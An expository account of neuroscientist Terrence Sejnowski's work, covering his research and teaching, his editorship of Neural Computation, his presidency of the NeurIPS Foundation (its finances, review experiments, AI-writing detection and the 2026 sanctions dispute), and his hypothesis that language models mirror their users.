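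That explanation is disputed too. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards and found that these weakened the association between a cue and its reward more when they came without any cue, which they took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests instead that animals treat different cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable, so that a cued reward protects the original association. The 1996 model also made the simplifying assumption that the brain has a ready-made signal for every moment after every cue. Its makers admitted that they had no biological model for this. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, argue that this would not scale to all the cues an animal might meet, and propose a network that learns its own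 sense of time. Montague and colleagues said only that dopamine carries prediction errors "in part", and this modest version still looks right.

### A textbook, a national programme and an online course

In 1992 Sejnowski and the philosopher Patricia Churchland, a colleague at UC San Diego, published *The Computational Brain*, an early textbook in the field. It explained how groups of neurons could represent and transform information, using NETtalk as one of its examples. Churchland and Sejnowski also sided against Fodor in the debate over symbols, arguing that facts about neurons narrow down which theories of the mind are plausible, so psychology and neuroscience have to develop together. MIT Press later published a 25th anniversary edition.

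Sejnowski was also one of many people who helped to plan the BRAIN Initiative, the largest American programme in neuroscience. He belonged to a group of scientists and engineers who proposed a Brain Activity Map, a project to develop tools for recording from whole circuits of neurons, since existing methods could follow only a few cells at a time. The proposal became the template for the initiative, and Sejnowski was in Washington when President Barack Obama launched it on 2 April 2013. He then sat on the committee that advised the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, on how to spend the initiative's money. The committee's report, *BRAIN 2025*, came out in June 2014, and NIH used it to set the programme's priorities.

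Sejnowski reached his largest audience through teaching. With Barbara Oakley, an engineering professor at Oakland University in Michigan, he created *Learning How to Learn*, a free-to-join Coursera course that opened in August 2014. It gives practical advice on spacing out study sessions, testing oneself and overcoming procrastination, and uses some neuroscience to explain why the advice works. About 300,000 people signed up for its first three runs. Enrolment reached 1 million in 2015, about 2 million by August 2017, 3 million by 2021 and 4 million by 2024. At the end of 2015 the New York Times called it the world's most popular online course. These figures count enrolments, and most people who enrol in free online courses never finish them. Sejnowski also co-wrote "The Memory Paradox" (2025), about why people still need to hold knowledge in memory when AI can supply it.

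### Prizes and current work

Sejnowski won the Gruber Neuroscience Prize in 2022 with Larry Abbott, Emery Brown and Haim Sompolinsky, for contributions to computational and theoretical neuroscience. In 2024 he shared the Brain Prize, the world's largest award for brain research, with Abbott and Sompolinsky. The Danish Lundbeck Foundation, which gives the prize, had already honoured the dopamine theory in 2017, with Dayan and Schultz among the winners. Sejnowski is also a member of the US national academies of sciences, medicine, engineering and inventors, and became a foreign member of Britain's Royal Society in 2025.

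At 79 he still holds the Crick Chair and his professorship, and directs the laboratory and the Crick-Jacobs Center. In October 2025 he won an NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which supports unusually risky research. It pays $3.5 million over five years, according to the Salk Institute's *Salk scientist Terrence Sejnowski receives 2025 NIH Director’s Pioneer Award* (2025). His project on working memory, the ability to keep recent information in mind, borrows an idea from AI.

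A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can relate a word to something much earlier in a conversation because the whole text remains available to it. The brain keeps no such record, yet a listener at the end of a lecture remembers what the speaker said at the beginning. In his abstract for the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke's *Temporal Context in Brains and Transformers*, Sejnowski suggests that waves of activity travelling across the cortex do a similar job. Because the waves move slowly, a neuron receives a delayed trace of earlier input along with the current signal. He estimates that the delays could cover about 100 milliseconds in the first visual area and minutes in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Because the waves would not cover hours, he also proposes changes in synapses that last 20 to 60 minutes and that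 the brain can then reuse.

Researchers have recorded travelling waves in many parts of the cortex, but the idea that these waves serve as memory is a guess, which the abstract describes as a working hypothesis. Sejnowski's group plans to simulate the mechanism in very large networks of model neurons, while collaborators look for the predicted patterns in rats, monkeys and people.

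## What has the journal Neural Computation done for the field?

*Neural Computation* is a monthly journal that Sejnowski founded with MIT Press in 1989 and has edited ever since. It publishes research on how brains compute and on machines inspired by them. The journal published the first full accounts of several methods behind today's AI, although most machine-learning researchers now publish elsewhere.

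### A field without a journal

For most of the 1980s, people who modelled neural networks had to publish in journals devoted to other subjects. The Boltzmann machine paper came out in *Cognitive Science* and the NETtalk paper in *Complex Systems*. But Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician at Boston University who had worked on such models since the late 1950s, recalled in *Towards building a neural networks community* (2010) that the editors of *Vision Research* and *Psychological Review* routinely returned his articles without review, saying they did not publish "that sort of thing". He replied that it made little sense to publish data and refuse the articles that could explain them.

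The field also had few meetings. Sejnowski organised a workshop on computational neuroscience at Woods Hole in the early 1980s, and in his 2018 talk he called it the first. A modelling conference in Arizona in 1983 drew about 50 people, which Grossberg says was large for the time.

Four years later, almost 2,000 people came to a neural network conference in San Diego. Grossberg founded the International Neural Network Society the same year, and 3,071 people joined it in 14 months. According to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, courses at Woods Hole and Caltech were turning students away, and a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed spending more than $400 million on the field over eight years.

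With so much interest in the field, the organisers began to compete. Paul Wallich described a "custody battle" between two organisations over its conferences and journals in *Two Societies Wage War Over Fertile Turf Of Hot, Young Field*. Grossberg's society already had a journal, *Neural Networks*, which he had founded, and the engineers' association IEEE started its own in 1990, so Sejnowski's journal was one of several. Sejnowski had even published in the first issue of *Neural Networks*, according to dblp's *Neural Networks, Volume 1*, a listing in an online bibliography of computer science. His paper, written with Paul Gorman, analysed the hidden units of a network that classified sonar echoes.

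### Short papers and named editors

Sejnowski, then at Johns Hopkins, announced *Neural Computation* on 11 August 1988 in AIList Digest (1988), an email newsletter for AI researchers. He wrote of the "twin scientific and engineering challenges of understanding the brain and building computers" and listed fields from neuroscience and linguistics to robotics and chip design. The journal would appear four times a year and cost an individual $45.

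The journal had an unusual format that limited research papers to 2,000 words, four figures and ten citations. Reviews of a whole area could have 5,000 words, eight figures and 100 citations, and anyone who wanted to write one could first send a one-page summary. Sejnowski said the short format was meant to let researchers in one discipline quickly keep up with important advances in the others.

All submissions went to Sejnowski. Authors could suggest one or more of 37 "action editors", and each accepted paper would appear with the name of the editor who had handled it, so readers could see who had vouched for it, though not who had reviewed it. The editors were as varied as the subject, and included Hinton, McClelland, the reinforcement-learning researcher Andrew Barto, the mathematician David Mumford, and physiologists who recorded from living cells. Gail Carpenter, Grossberg's closest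 collaborator, was also an editor, so the rivalry between the journals did not split the field into camps.

dblp's *Neural Computation, Volume 1* lists 51 papers from the journal's first year. One issue has Rodney Brooks's paper on a walking robot next to a model of the scratch reflex. Another has Gerald Tesauro's report of a backgammon program's victory at a computer games tournament, a few pages from work on how people see three-dimensional shape in moving objects. The length limits can't have been strict, since the first article, Richard Lippmann's review of neural networks for speech recognition, was 38 pages long.

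Lippmann was also an action editor. Eight of the 13 papers in the first issue had at least one author from the editorial or advisory board, Hinton and Rumelhart among them. Editors of a new journal often ask friends to write for the first issue, and in a field this small the people best qualified to edit were also the obvious authors. But this meant that the journal's editors were often judging one another's work from the beginning.

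### Five papers that mattered later

The last issue of 1989 contained a paper by Yann LeCun and six colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories on reading handwritten digits from American zip codes. They used an early convolutional network, which processed each image through small windows, five pixels by five, and applied the same 25 weights at every position, so a stroke it had learned to detect in one corner could be detected anywhere. The first hidden layer had 19,968 connections but only 1,068 separate numbers to learn, which made it much harder for the network to memorise its 7,291 training digits. It got about 5% of 2,007 new digits wrong. In 2012 Hinton and two students used a far larger convolutional network in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, and cut the error rate from 26% to about 15%. Nearly all of computer vision then switched to the method. Sejnowski puts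 the long delay down to the need for more computing power, which grew a million-fold, as well as better training methods and many more labelled images.

In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton published "Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts". They trained several small networks, the experts, together with a gating network that decides how much weight each expert gets for a given input. The difficulty is to make the experts specialise. Suppose the right answer is 4, expert A gives 0, expert B gives 4, and the gate trusts them equally. The blended answer is 2. A rule that corrects the blend will push both experts upwards, including B, which was already right. The 1991 paper instead compares each expert with the right answer separately, by minimising

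E = −log Σ gᵢ e^(−(d − oᵢ)²/2)

where d is the right answer, oᵢ is the answer of expert i and gᵢ is the gate's trust in it. Each expert then learns in proportion to its share of the sum. Here B has 99.97% of the sum and no error to correct, while A has 0.03% and hardly changes, and the gate learns to send similar inputs to B. Many large language models now use a descendant of this idea. They run only a few experts for each word, so the model can hold far more weights than it uses at any one moment. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion at a time.

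"Long Short-Term Memory", by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, appeared in *Neural Computation* in 1997. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its activity back into itself. To learn that an early input mattered, it has to pass an error signal back through every later step, each of which multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.003% of the signal survives 100 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added memory cells in which the factor is exactly 1, with gates that learn when to write to a cell and when to read from it. According to the abstract, reproduced in ScholarHub's *Neural Computation*, the network could learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. A follow-up in the same journal in 2000 added a third gate, which lets a cell forget. These networks ran much of the world's speech recognition and machine translation in the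 mid-2010s, until transformers replaced them.

The other two papers continued the work on Boltzmann machines. Hinton's 2002 paper introduced contrastive divergence, a shortcut that made a simplified Boltzmann machine practical to train. Four years later he, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed how to stack these machines by training the first on the data, the second on the activity of the first's hidden units, and so on. After a final round of adjustment, their network misread 1.25% of the digits in MNIST, a standard test of handwriting recognition, compared with about 1.5% for the best comparable network trained only by backpropagation. The result began the revival of deep networks that Hinton later recalled in his Nobel lecture.

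It is hard to say how much of this credit belongs to the journal. Its competitors would probably have taken some of these papers, and the Bell Laboratories group and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also presented their work at the NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS. But a journal had room for longer papers. The conference version of long short-term memory has seven pages, while the version in *Neural Computation* has 46, with the full mathematics and a long series of experiments. By then Sejnowski had evidently dropped his rule against long articles. Researchers also still cite the journal version of his own 1995 paper with Bell on separating mixed signals.

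Four of the five papers had an author from the 1988 list of editors, either Hinton or Lawrence Jackel of Bell Laboratories. "Long Short-Term Memory" is the exception, and is probably the most cited of the five. Hochreiter was in Munich and had not yet finished his doctorate. Schmidhuber, who had supervised his 1991 diploma thesis, was in Lugano.

### After machine learning moved out

The paper that introduced the transformer in 2017 came out first as a preprint, a version that authors post online before review, and then at NeurIPS. By then this was the normal route. Conferences decide within months, and anyone can read their papers for free. Machine-learning researchers had also begun to set up their own journals. In 2001 about 40 editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in protest at its subscription prices and backed the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Under the *Submission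 Guidelines and Editorial Policies* of a newer sister journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, anyone can read the reviews as well as the papers, and the editors refuse expanded versions of conference papers, which journals used to publish regularly.

*Neural Computation* was slower to make its papers freely available. An old, undated author agreement from MIT Press let authors put only draft versions online during the first year after publication. The journal now offers open access as an option.

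Sejnowski has meanwhile steered the journal towards neuroscience. In *Editorial* (January 2015), he wrote that its goal had been to provide a home for the best "computational approaches to understanding brain function". His 1988 announcement had also covered engineering. He linked the journal's future to the BRAIN Initiative, which he expected to increase data a thousandfold within a decade, and invited papers on how to analyse it, from maps of the brain's wiring to recordings from many electrodes. The journal stopped printing on paper with that issue. It was appearing monthly, and a year's subscription cost an institution $1,075, up from $90 in 1988.

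The journal still publishes this mixture, on a smaller scale. The first issue of the 2025 volume, listed in dblp's *Neural Computation, Volume 37*, has a paper comparing how people learn from errors with modern reinforcement learning, and another on a statistical test for sudden changes that a recurrent network detects.

By the usual measures, *Neural Computation* is now a respectable specialist journal. Its impact factor, the average number of citations in one year to papers from the previous two, was about 3.3 for 2021, and MyHuiBan's *Neural Computation*, an entry on a site that lists journals, gives 2.1. TU Dresden's *Neural Computation* page lists three ratings for 2023 from the database Scopus. The first is 6.3, which is higher mainly because it counts citations over four years. The second, which adjusts for how much each field cites, is 1.13, where 1 is the average. The third, which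 gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals, is 0.95. None of these figures reflects old papers that people still use, and those papers matter most for this journal.

### An editor's own papers

Sejnowski regularly publishes in the journal he edits. The papers he has co-written for it include a 2008 study of irregular firing in single neurons, a 2024 paper on how much information a synapse can store, and a 2026 paper on how brain chemicals could switch a network between behaviours.

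Sejnowski wrote his best-known recent paper, *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022), alone, and much of it is opinion. It argues that language models may mirror the people who talk to them. The paper went through nine preprint versions between July and November 2022, and *Neural Computation* published it in early 2023. The Salk Institute (2023) noted in its press release that Sejnowski was the journal's editor-in-chief.

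It is unclear whether *Neural Computation* has a written rule for its editors' own submissions, or which editor decided on this one. At another publisher, Ubiquity, *Journal editors as authors* requires that a different editor handle the paper, that the editor who wrote it have no access to the reviews or the reviewers' names, and that the published version include a note explaining these arrangements. Sage tightened its rules in August 2026. *Editor guide to Sage editorial & publishing policies* (2026), which summarizes the changes, lists a limit of three research articles a year by an editor-in-chief in their own journal and a compulsory conflict-of-interest statement.

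Such rules reduce the problem but can't remove it. An editor-in-chief usually has a say in who the other editors are, so whoever takes over the paper is judging a senior colleague. Still, there is no sign that the journal treated Sejnowski leniently. The preprint had been public for months, and anyone could have criticised it.

The conflict of interest matters less for a laboratory result, because other groups can test it. Independent component analysis would have spread wherever Sejnowski had published it, since anybody with a computer could try the method. Readers have fewer ways to test an essay about what language models are, so they rely more on the judgement of the reviewers and the editor. Publication in *Neural Computation* is therefore weaker evidence that the 2023 paper was independently scrutinised than publication in a journal run by somebody else would have been.

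## What is the NeurIPS Foundation, and how has Sejnowski led it?

The Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation is a non-profit corporation in California that runs NeurIPS, the largest of the three leading conferences on machine learning. Sejnowski has been its unpaid president since 1993. Committees that change every year choose the papers and make most of the rules, so he is not responsible for many of the conference's best-known decisions. But he shares responsibility for the board above them, which looks after the foundation's money, name and legal position.

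### From a ski resort to a foundation

In the mid-1980s, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Bell Laboratories organised an annual invitation-only workshop for neural network researchers at Snowbird, a ski resort in Utah. In 1986 participants proposed an open conference to complement it, for people who studied biological networks as well as those who built artificial ones. It first took place in Denver in November 1987, a few months after the San Diego conference that had drawn almost 2,000 people. Edward Posner, an information theorist at Caltech, was the conference president, and his colleague Yaser Abu-Mostafa ran the programme.

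The new meeting was much smaller. Paper Copilot's *NIPS Statistics* lists 90 papers for 1987 and 144 for 1991. According to Brunelle's *NeurIPS 2025 Retrospective* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled in a talk that year that only a couple of hundred people came in the 1990s and that they spent most of the day skiing. The workshops after the main conference stayed at ski resorts until 2013, by which time they had grown too big for them.

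The engineers' association IEEE sponsored the first conference. Posner later created a separate foundation. *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc*, a copy of its tax return on the public-records site Siviq, lists 1992 as the year of formation. As a corporation, the foundation can sign hotel contracts several years ahead and carry a surplus from one meeting to the next, which a committee that serves for one year can't easily do. Because it is a charity, American donors can also deduct their gifts from their taxes.

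Posner died in a cycling accident in June 1993, and Sejnowski succeeded him. Sejnowski has led the foundation for all except its first year or so, though he founded neither it nor the conference. He is still president, according to NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026).

### Who decides what

The board has 15 members in 2026, including its three officers. Eight list a company as their employer, and four of those work for Google or Google DeepMind. Sejnowski is the only one at a biological research institute. Most members have joined the board after serving as general chair, the person in overall charge of one year's conference.

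The foundation's tax returns list Sejnowski as president, Marian Stewart Bartlett as treasurer and Michael Mozer as secretary in every year since 2017, according to ProPublica's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc*. Bartlett was once Sejnowski's doctoral student. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2019* (2019) lists the Salk Institute as the affiliation of Mary Ellen Perry, who was executive director for many years.

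People who attend NeurIPS or publish there have no vote, because the foundation has no members with the power to elect the board or approve its decisions, according to the return that Sejnowski signed in September 2024. The foundation also had no employees and no independent audit of its accounts, although it did have a conflict-of-interest policy. Its bylaws are available on request. This arrangement is common for a small charity but loose for an organisation with millions of dollars and great influence over careers. Researchers can complain at a yearly town hall, but refusing to take part has been more effective.

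A volunteer committee runs each conference. In 2026 it includes a general chair, several programme chairs, and chairs for workshops, ethics review and scientific integrity, among others. The programme chairs have the final say over papers. They rely on a hierarchy that in 2025 consisted of 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

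The reviewers score a paper and write comments, and the authors reply. An area chair, who handles a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. A senior area chair checks the recommendation, and the programme chairs look again at borderline papers and those with unusual scores. The scores are only advice. In 2025 some highly rated papers were rejected because an area chair had found a serious flaw that the reviewers had missed, and some with poor ratings were accepted because an area chair argued for them.

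Most of these people are also authors, so the organisers can penalise them through their own papers. Since 2025 they have been able to withhold a paper's reviews from authors who are late with their own reviewing. They also rejected 11 papers that year because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. *Reflections* does not explain how this was fair to the other co-authors. In 2026 the organisers also began withholding reviews from area chairs, who cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they finish their assigned summaries, according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026).

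### Money and size

The foundation's financial year ends in May, so each row below pairs a December conference with the accounts that include it. The financial figures come from ProPublica, except those for 2024, which come from Siviq.

| Conference | Papers submitted | Income | Spending | Net assets in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Montreal | 1,678 | $1.1 million | $0.9 million | $2.0 million |
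| 2017, Long Beach | 3,240 | $5.1 million | $3.8 million | $4.7 million |
| 2020, online | 9,467 | $3.5 million | $1.5 million | $13.8 million |
| 2023, New Orleans | 12,343 | $10.8 million | $8.0 million | $17.1 million |
| 2024, Vancouver | 15,671 | $15.2 million | $10.0 million | $22.3 million |

NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. The acceptance rate has barely changed and was between 24% and 27% each year from 2023 to 2025, according to MyHuiBan's *Conference Information*.

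Attendance also grew. Tickets for the 2018 conference sold out in less than 12 minutes, and more than 16,000 people came in 2023, according to *NeurIPS 2025 Conference Summary Trends*, an overview by the software company IntuitionLabs. The 2026 meeting, the fortieth, runs from 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. Its organisers received 454 valid workshop proposals and had room for 102, according to NeurIPS (2026).

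In the year to May 2024, the foundation got 61% of its income from registration fees, 25% from contributions, probably mostly from corporate sponsors, and 12% from investments. It spent $5.7 million on conferences and meetings, $1.1 million on outside managers and $0.8 million on travel. Its reserves at the end of the following year would have covered more than two years of spending. The foundation has good reason to keep a reserve. When the 2021 conference took place online, income fell to $1.3 million and the foundation lost $494,000, which it could easily absorb. Whether it needs this much is more doubtful, since the same money could lower fees for students or pay for more outreach. The foundation has a small grants programme to bring more people into AI, and in 2026 it chose six projects from 134 applications, according to NeurIPS (2026).

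### The change of name

Until 2018 the conference's abbreviation was NIPS. The word is an ethnic slur against Japanese people and slang for nipples, and some attendees joked about the name on T-shirts and at parties. That year, after reports of sexual harassment at machine-learning conferences, more than a hundred academics signed a letter asking the board to change the name.

The board could keep the abbreviation, alter it, or rename the conference. Opponents of a change said the name had 30 years of scientific reputation behind it, its double meanings existed only in some varieties of English, and a new name would do nothing about harassment. The board polled people who had attended in the previous five years. About 2,270 replied, but they did not agree on a change, and no alternative had broad support. In October the board announced that it would keep the name.

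The poll was obviously flawed because it left out anyone the atmosphere had kept away, and the great majority of those who answered were men. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and the chip company Nvidia, started a petition that gathered about 2,000 signatures, and some researchers began to write "NeurIPS". In November the board adopted that abbreviation, admitting with some humour that it was catching up with its own community, but kept the full name.

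This decision was the board's, and Sejnowski was its president. He shares responsibility for both the refusal and the reversal with the other members, who included Corinna Cortes of Google, Neil Lawrence (then at the University of Sheffield), and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft.

### Impact statements and ethics review

In 2020 the organisers required authors to add a broader impact statement covering the ethical aspects of their work and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. It was the first rule of its kind at a major AI conference. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and several colleagues had suggested something similar for all of computing, arguing that researchers routinely advertised the benefits of their work and left others to consider the harms.

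Many authors objected that a mathematician who proves a theorem about optimisation has little idea where people will use it, and that training in machine learning does not teach anyone to forecast social effects. Some also feared that reviewers would punish unpopular applications. The organisers partly addressed these complaints by letting authors state that the requirement did not apply to their paper. They also reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, for example if its main purpose was to cause injury.

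Scholars who later studied the statements found that some were much more specific than others. A paragraph about possible misuse is easy to write, and reviewers can hardly tell a careful forecast from a guess. In 2021 the programme chairs replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which asks about negative impacts as well as limitations, data and the pay of human participants. Reviewers can also flag a paper for specialist ethics reviewers, who advise the programme chairs but do not normally make the decision. The ethics review continues, and the 2026 committee has three chairs for it.

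The 2020 committee made the original rule. Hugo Larochelle was its general chair, and its programme chairs included Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Hsuan-Tien Lin. All three have since joined the board that governs the foundation. Sejnowski presided over the foundation, but it left the decision to the committee.

### How much of reviewing is luck

In 2014 the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent 10% of submissions to two groups of reviewers, neither of which knew about the other. The groups disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers, or 26%. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment when the conference was much larger and found disagreement on 23% of the duplicated papers.

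The disagreement is larger among accepted papers alone. In 2021 the other group would have rejected 50.6% of them. This is consistent with disagreement on 23% of all submissions because most submissions are rejected. If each group accepts 227 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 230, then about 115 are accepted only by group A and about 115 only by group B. Group B would therefore reject about half of group A's 227 papers. If both groups had chosen papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of submissions, and each would have rejected 77% of the other's choices. Reviewing is clearly more consistent than random selection, but well short of perfect agreement.

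Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but their conclusion fits the duplicate experiments, in which the groups agreed far more about what to reject than about what to accept.

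The organisers published the results and kept the acceptance rate at about a quarter. They could have accepted more papers, which would have made the accepted list less arbitrary, or told authors that luck was involved. The programme chairs of 2014 and 2021 deserve credit for running the tests, which took some courage.

The problem came back as the conference grew. When the 2025 decisions came out in September, researchers complained that highly rated papers had been rejected, and some suspected that the organisers had run out of space. The programme chairs replied that the venue could easily have held more papers than they accepted, so space had played a negligible role compared with scientific merit. They admitted that decisions had become noisier. They had needed more first-time area chairs, and some reviewers had raised their scores only to end an argument with authors, then criticised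 the paper in private. The chairs said they could not reopen individual cases because giving everyone a fair hearing would have added weeks to the schedule. That is a reasonable defence of the timetable, but showing that the 2025 decisions were as consistent as earlier ones would require another duplicate experiment.

### Papers that machines wrote

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, analyzed the papers accepted in 2025 and found more than 100 invented references in about 50 of them, or roughly 1% of the total. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) mentions these references, which are a sign that authors had used AI without checking its output.

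The chairs of the 2026 position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, set stricter rules on AI writing than the main conference did. They required authors to write the final text themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. They then checked the submissions with a detector from the company Pangram. In June they rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, without review, and required proof that another 123 had followed the rule, according to NeurIPS (2026).

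Pangram's program splits a paper into passages and estimates whether each contains AI-written text. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages that the program flags. The chairs rejected 77 papers with scores of at least 90% on that evidence alone. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% and had some other warning sign, such as an author with several solo papers in the same track. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. Authors with a right of appeal had to supply a version history that showed their argument before and after the AI edits.

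The detector did very well on purely human text, scoring none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, at 50% or more. It is less clear whether it can separate heavy editing, which the chairs regarded as borderline, from writing that an AI did on an author's behalf. The chairs tested this with twelve kinds of AI use on only ten short passages. The detector flagged none of the permitted kinds, but ten passages are a small basis for rejecting 178 papers. The scores also depended on the settings. When the chairs shortened the passages from about 300 words to about 100, the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

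They conceded that authors who used AI extensively but responsibly often could not be distinguished from those who broke the rules. They said such authors should keep records, because volunteer reviewers should not have to work out who had complied. That seems fair for a rule that authors knew about in advance, though it is harder on people who don't save successive versions of their work. Meanwhile, the main conference has been testing AI as an aid to reviewers. In 2026 it randomly assigned participating reviewers' papers to be reviewed with no AI, with a chatbot and little guidance, or with a chatbot and structured guidance, according to NeurIPS (2026).

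### The sanctions dispute

The most damaging dispute of 2026 arose within the foundation. On 23 March the organisers published a handbook that tied submissions to US sanctions law, which applies to the foundation as a Californian corporation. The foundation had previously applied the Specially Designated Nationals list, which often targets militants and drug traffickers, but the handbook linked to a government search tool that covers many more organisations. Read literally, the new rule would have excluded researchers at large Chinese companies. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) mentions Huawei and SenseTime.

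On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and reviewing for the conference. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology announced that it would stop funding trips to NeurIPS and redirect the money to other meetings. Soon afterwards NeurIPS withdrew the rule and apologised, as Baptista of Reuters reported the same day. It said the link was a mistake caused by a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and that only the narrower list applied.

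The foundation had some alternatives to obeying the law, though few. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist who studies neural systems at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook should have made clear whether the organisers had asked the Treasury for exemptions. Other researchers wanted the foundation to leave American jurisdiction. The law is also less strict than the handbook implied. In 2004 the Treasury clarified that ordinary peer review and copy-editing of papers from embargoed countries are legal, though rewriting a paper or co-writing it with a sanctioned party might not be.

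NeurIPS (2026) accepted responsibility "as an organization" and said the year's organising committee had been saddened to learn of the miscommunication. The fault therefore lay with the body Sejnowski heads rather than with the volunteers, although the apology names no individual. The mistake may be connected to how the foundation runs itself. In the year to May 2024 it spent $5,426 of its $8 million budget on legal fees, while taking papers from almost every country with a research university.

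The reversal took four days, but in April some Chinese scientists were still refusing invitations to help oversee the reviewing, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

### Is it still a meeting about brains?

Early NeurIPS meetings mixed engineering problems with computer models of real nervous systems, but papers on machine learning, AI and statistics now dominate the proceedings. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, called NeurIPS "a leading neuroscience conference" in its report on the dispute, though few people in machine learning would describe it that way.

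The foundation has changed its stated purpose accordingly. The tax return that Sejnowski signed in 2024 still gives the purpose as the exchange of research on neural information processing in its "biological, technological, mathematical, and theoretical aspects". The purpose given on its website in 2026 is to exchange research advances in AI and machine learning, with no mention of biology.

The conference's named lectures also shifted towards machine learning. The Posner Lecture, named in honour of the founder, went to Sejnowski in 2012, to Peter Dayan, his former postdoctoral fellow, in 2013 and to Hopfield in 2014. From 2016 to 2021 every lecturer was a machine-learning researcher. The foundation's emeritus members include Eve Marder, who studies the nervous systems of crabs and lobsters, and Jack Cowan, a pioneer of mathematical models of the cortex. Sejnowski is the only comparable figure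 on the current board.

Nobody seems to have decided to push neuroscience out. NeurIPS still invites neuroscience papers, and neuroscientists still publish there. But the commercial success of deep learning after 2012 brought in thousands of new authors, most of whom had no interest in brains. Neuroscientists had already started their own conference, COSYNE, in 2004. One of its founders, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the original sanctions rule would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

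The foundation could have done more to hold neuroscience and machine learning together. The 2026 conference has separate chairs for position papers, datasets, competitions, creative AI and reproducibility, but none for neuroscience. Reserving a track for neuroscience would have taken little effort, and a board with a neuroscientist as president could have asked for one. But a separate track might only have made the split official, and the founders wanted people to attend one another's talks.

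Sejnowski's clearest documented effort to close the gap is the Sejnowski-Hinton Prize, although the first winning paper had appeared in the journal *Nature Communications*.

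## What does Sejnowski mean by saying that language models mirror their users?

Sejnowski's mirror hypothesis is that a large language model reflects the intelligence and beliefs of the person talking to it. He described it in "Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test", which he posted online in July 2022 and later published in his own journal. The last preprint version came out two weeks before ChatGPT, so the paper is mainly about two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, a chatbot that few people outside Google had used.

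The title refers to the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that judges did no better than chance at telling three suitably prompted AI systems from people. Sejnowski suggested that such conversations may test the human instead, which he called a reverse Turing test.

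### A talking dog and three interviews

Sejnowski begins with a joke. A driver sees a sign offering a talking dog for sale and stops to meet it. The dog says it used to work for the CIA, eavesdropping on foreigners who never suspected it could understand them. The astonished driver asks the price. The owner wants only ten dollars, because the dog made it all up and has never left home.

The driver is impressed that the dog can talk, while the owner cares that its stories are false. People who tried language models in 2022 had both reactions, and Sejnowski compared three published interviews that led to opposite conclusions.

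LaMDA impressed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research. In *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness* (2022), an essay for The Economist dated 9 June, he described a kindergarten playground to it. A girl called Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion and looks briefly at Ramesh. Mateo squashes the flower in his fist, which seems to please Ramesh. Agüera y Arcas asked what Lucy might be thinking, and LaMDA suggested that she felt slighted or thought Mateo a bully. He then asked why Ramesh might be pleased if he had tried to play with Lucy earlier. LaMDA answered that Lucy was learning that Mateo might not always be a good playmate. It also said that Mateo had a crushed yellow flower in his hand, although nobody had mentioned the colour.

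A reader has to work out how Ramesh felt about what Lucy had learned about Mateo to answer the question about Ramesh. Agüera y Arcas called this "high order social modelling" and wrote that such conversations had made him feel the ground shift under his feet.

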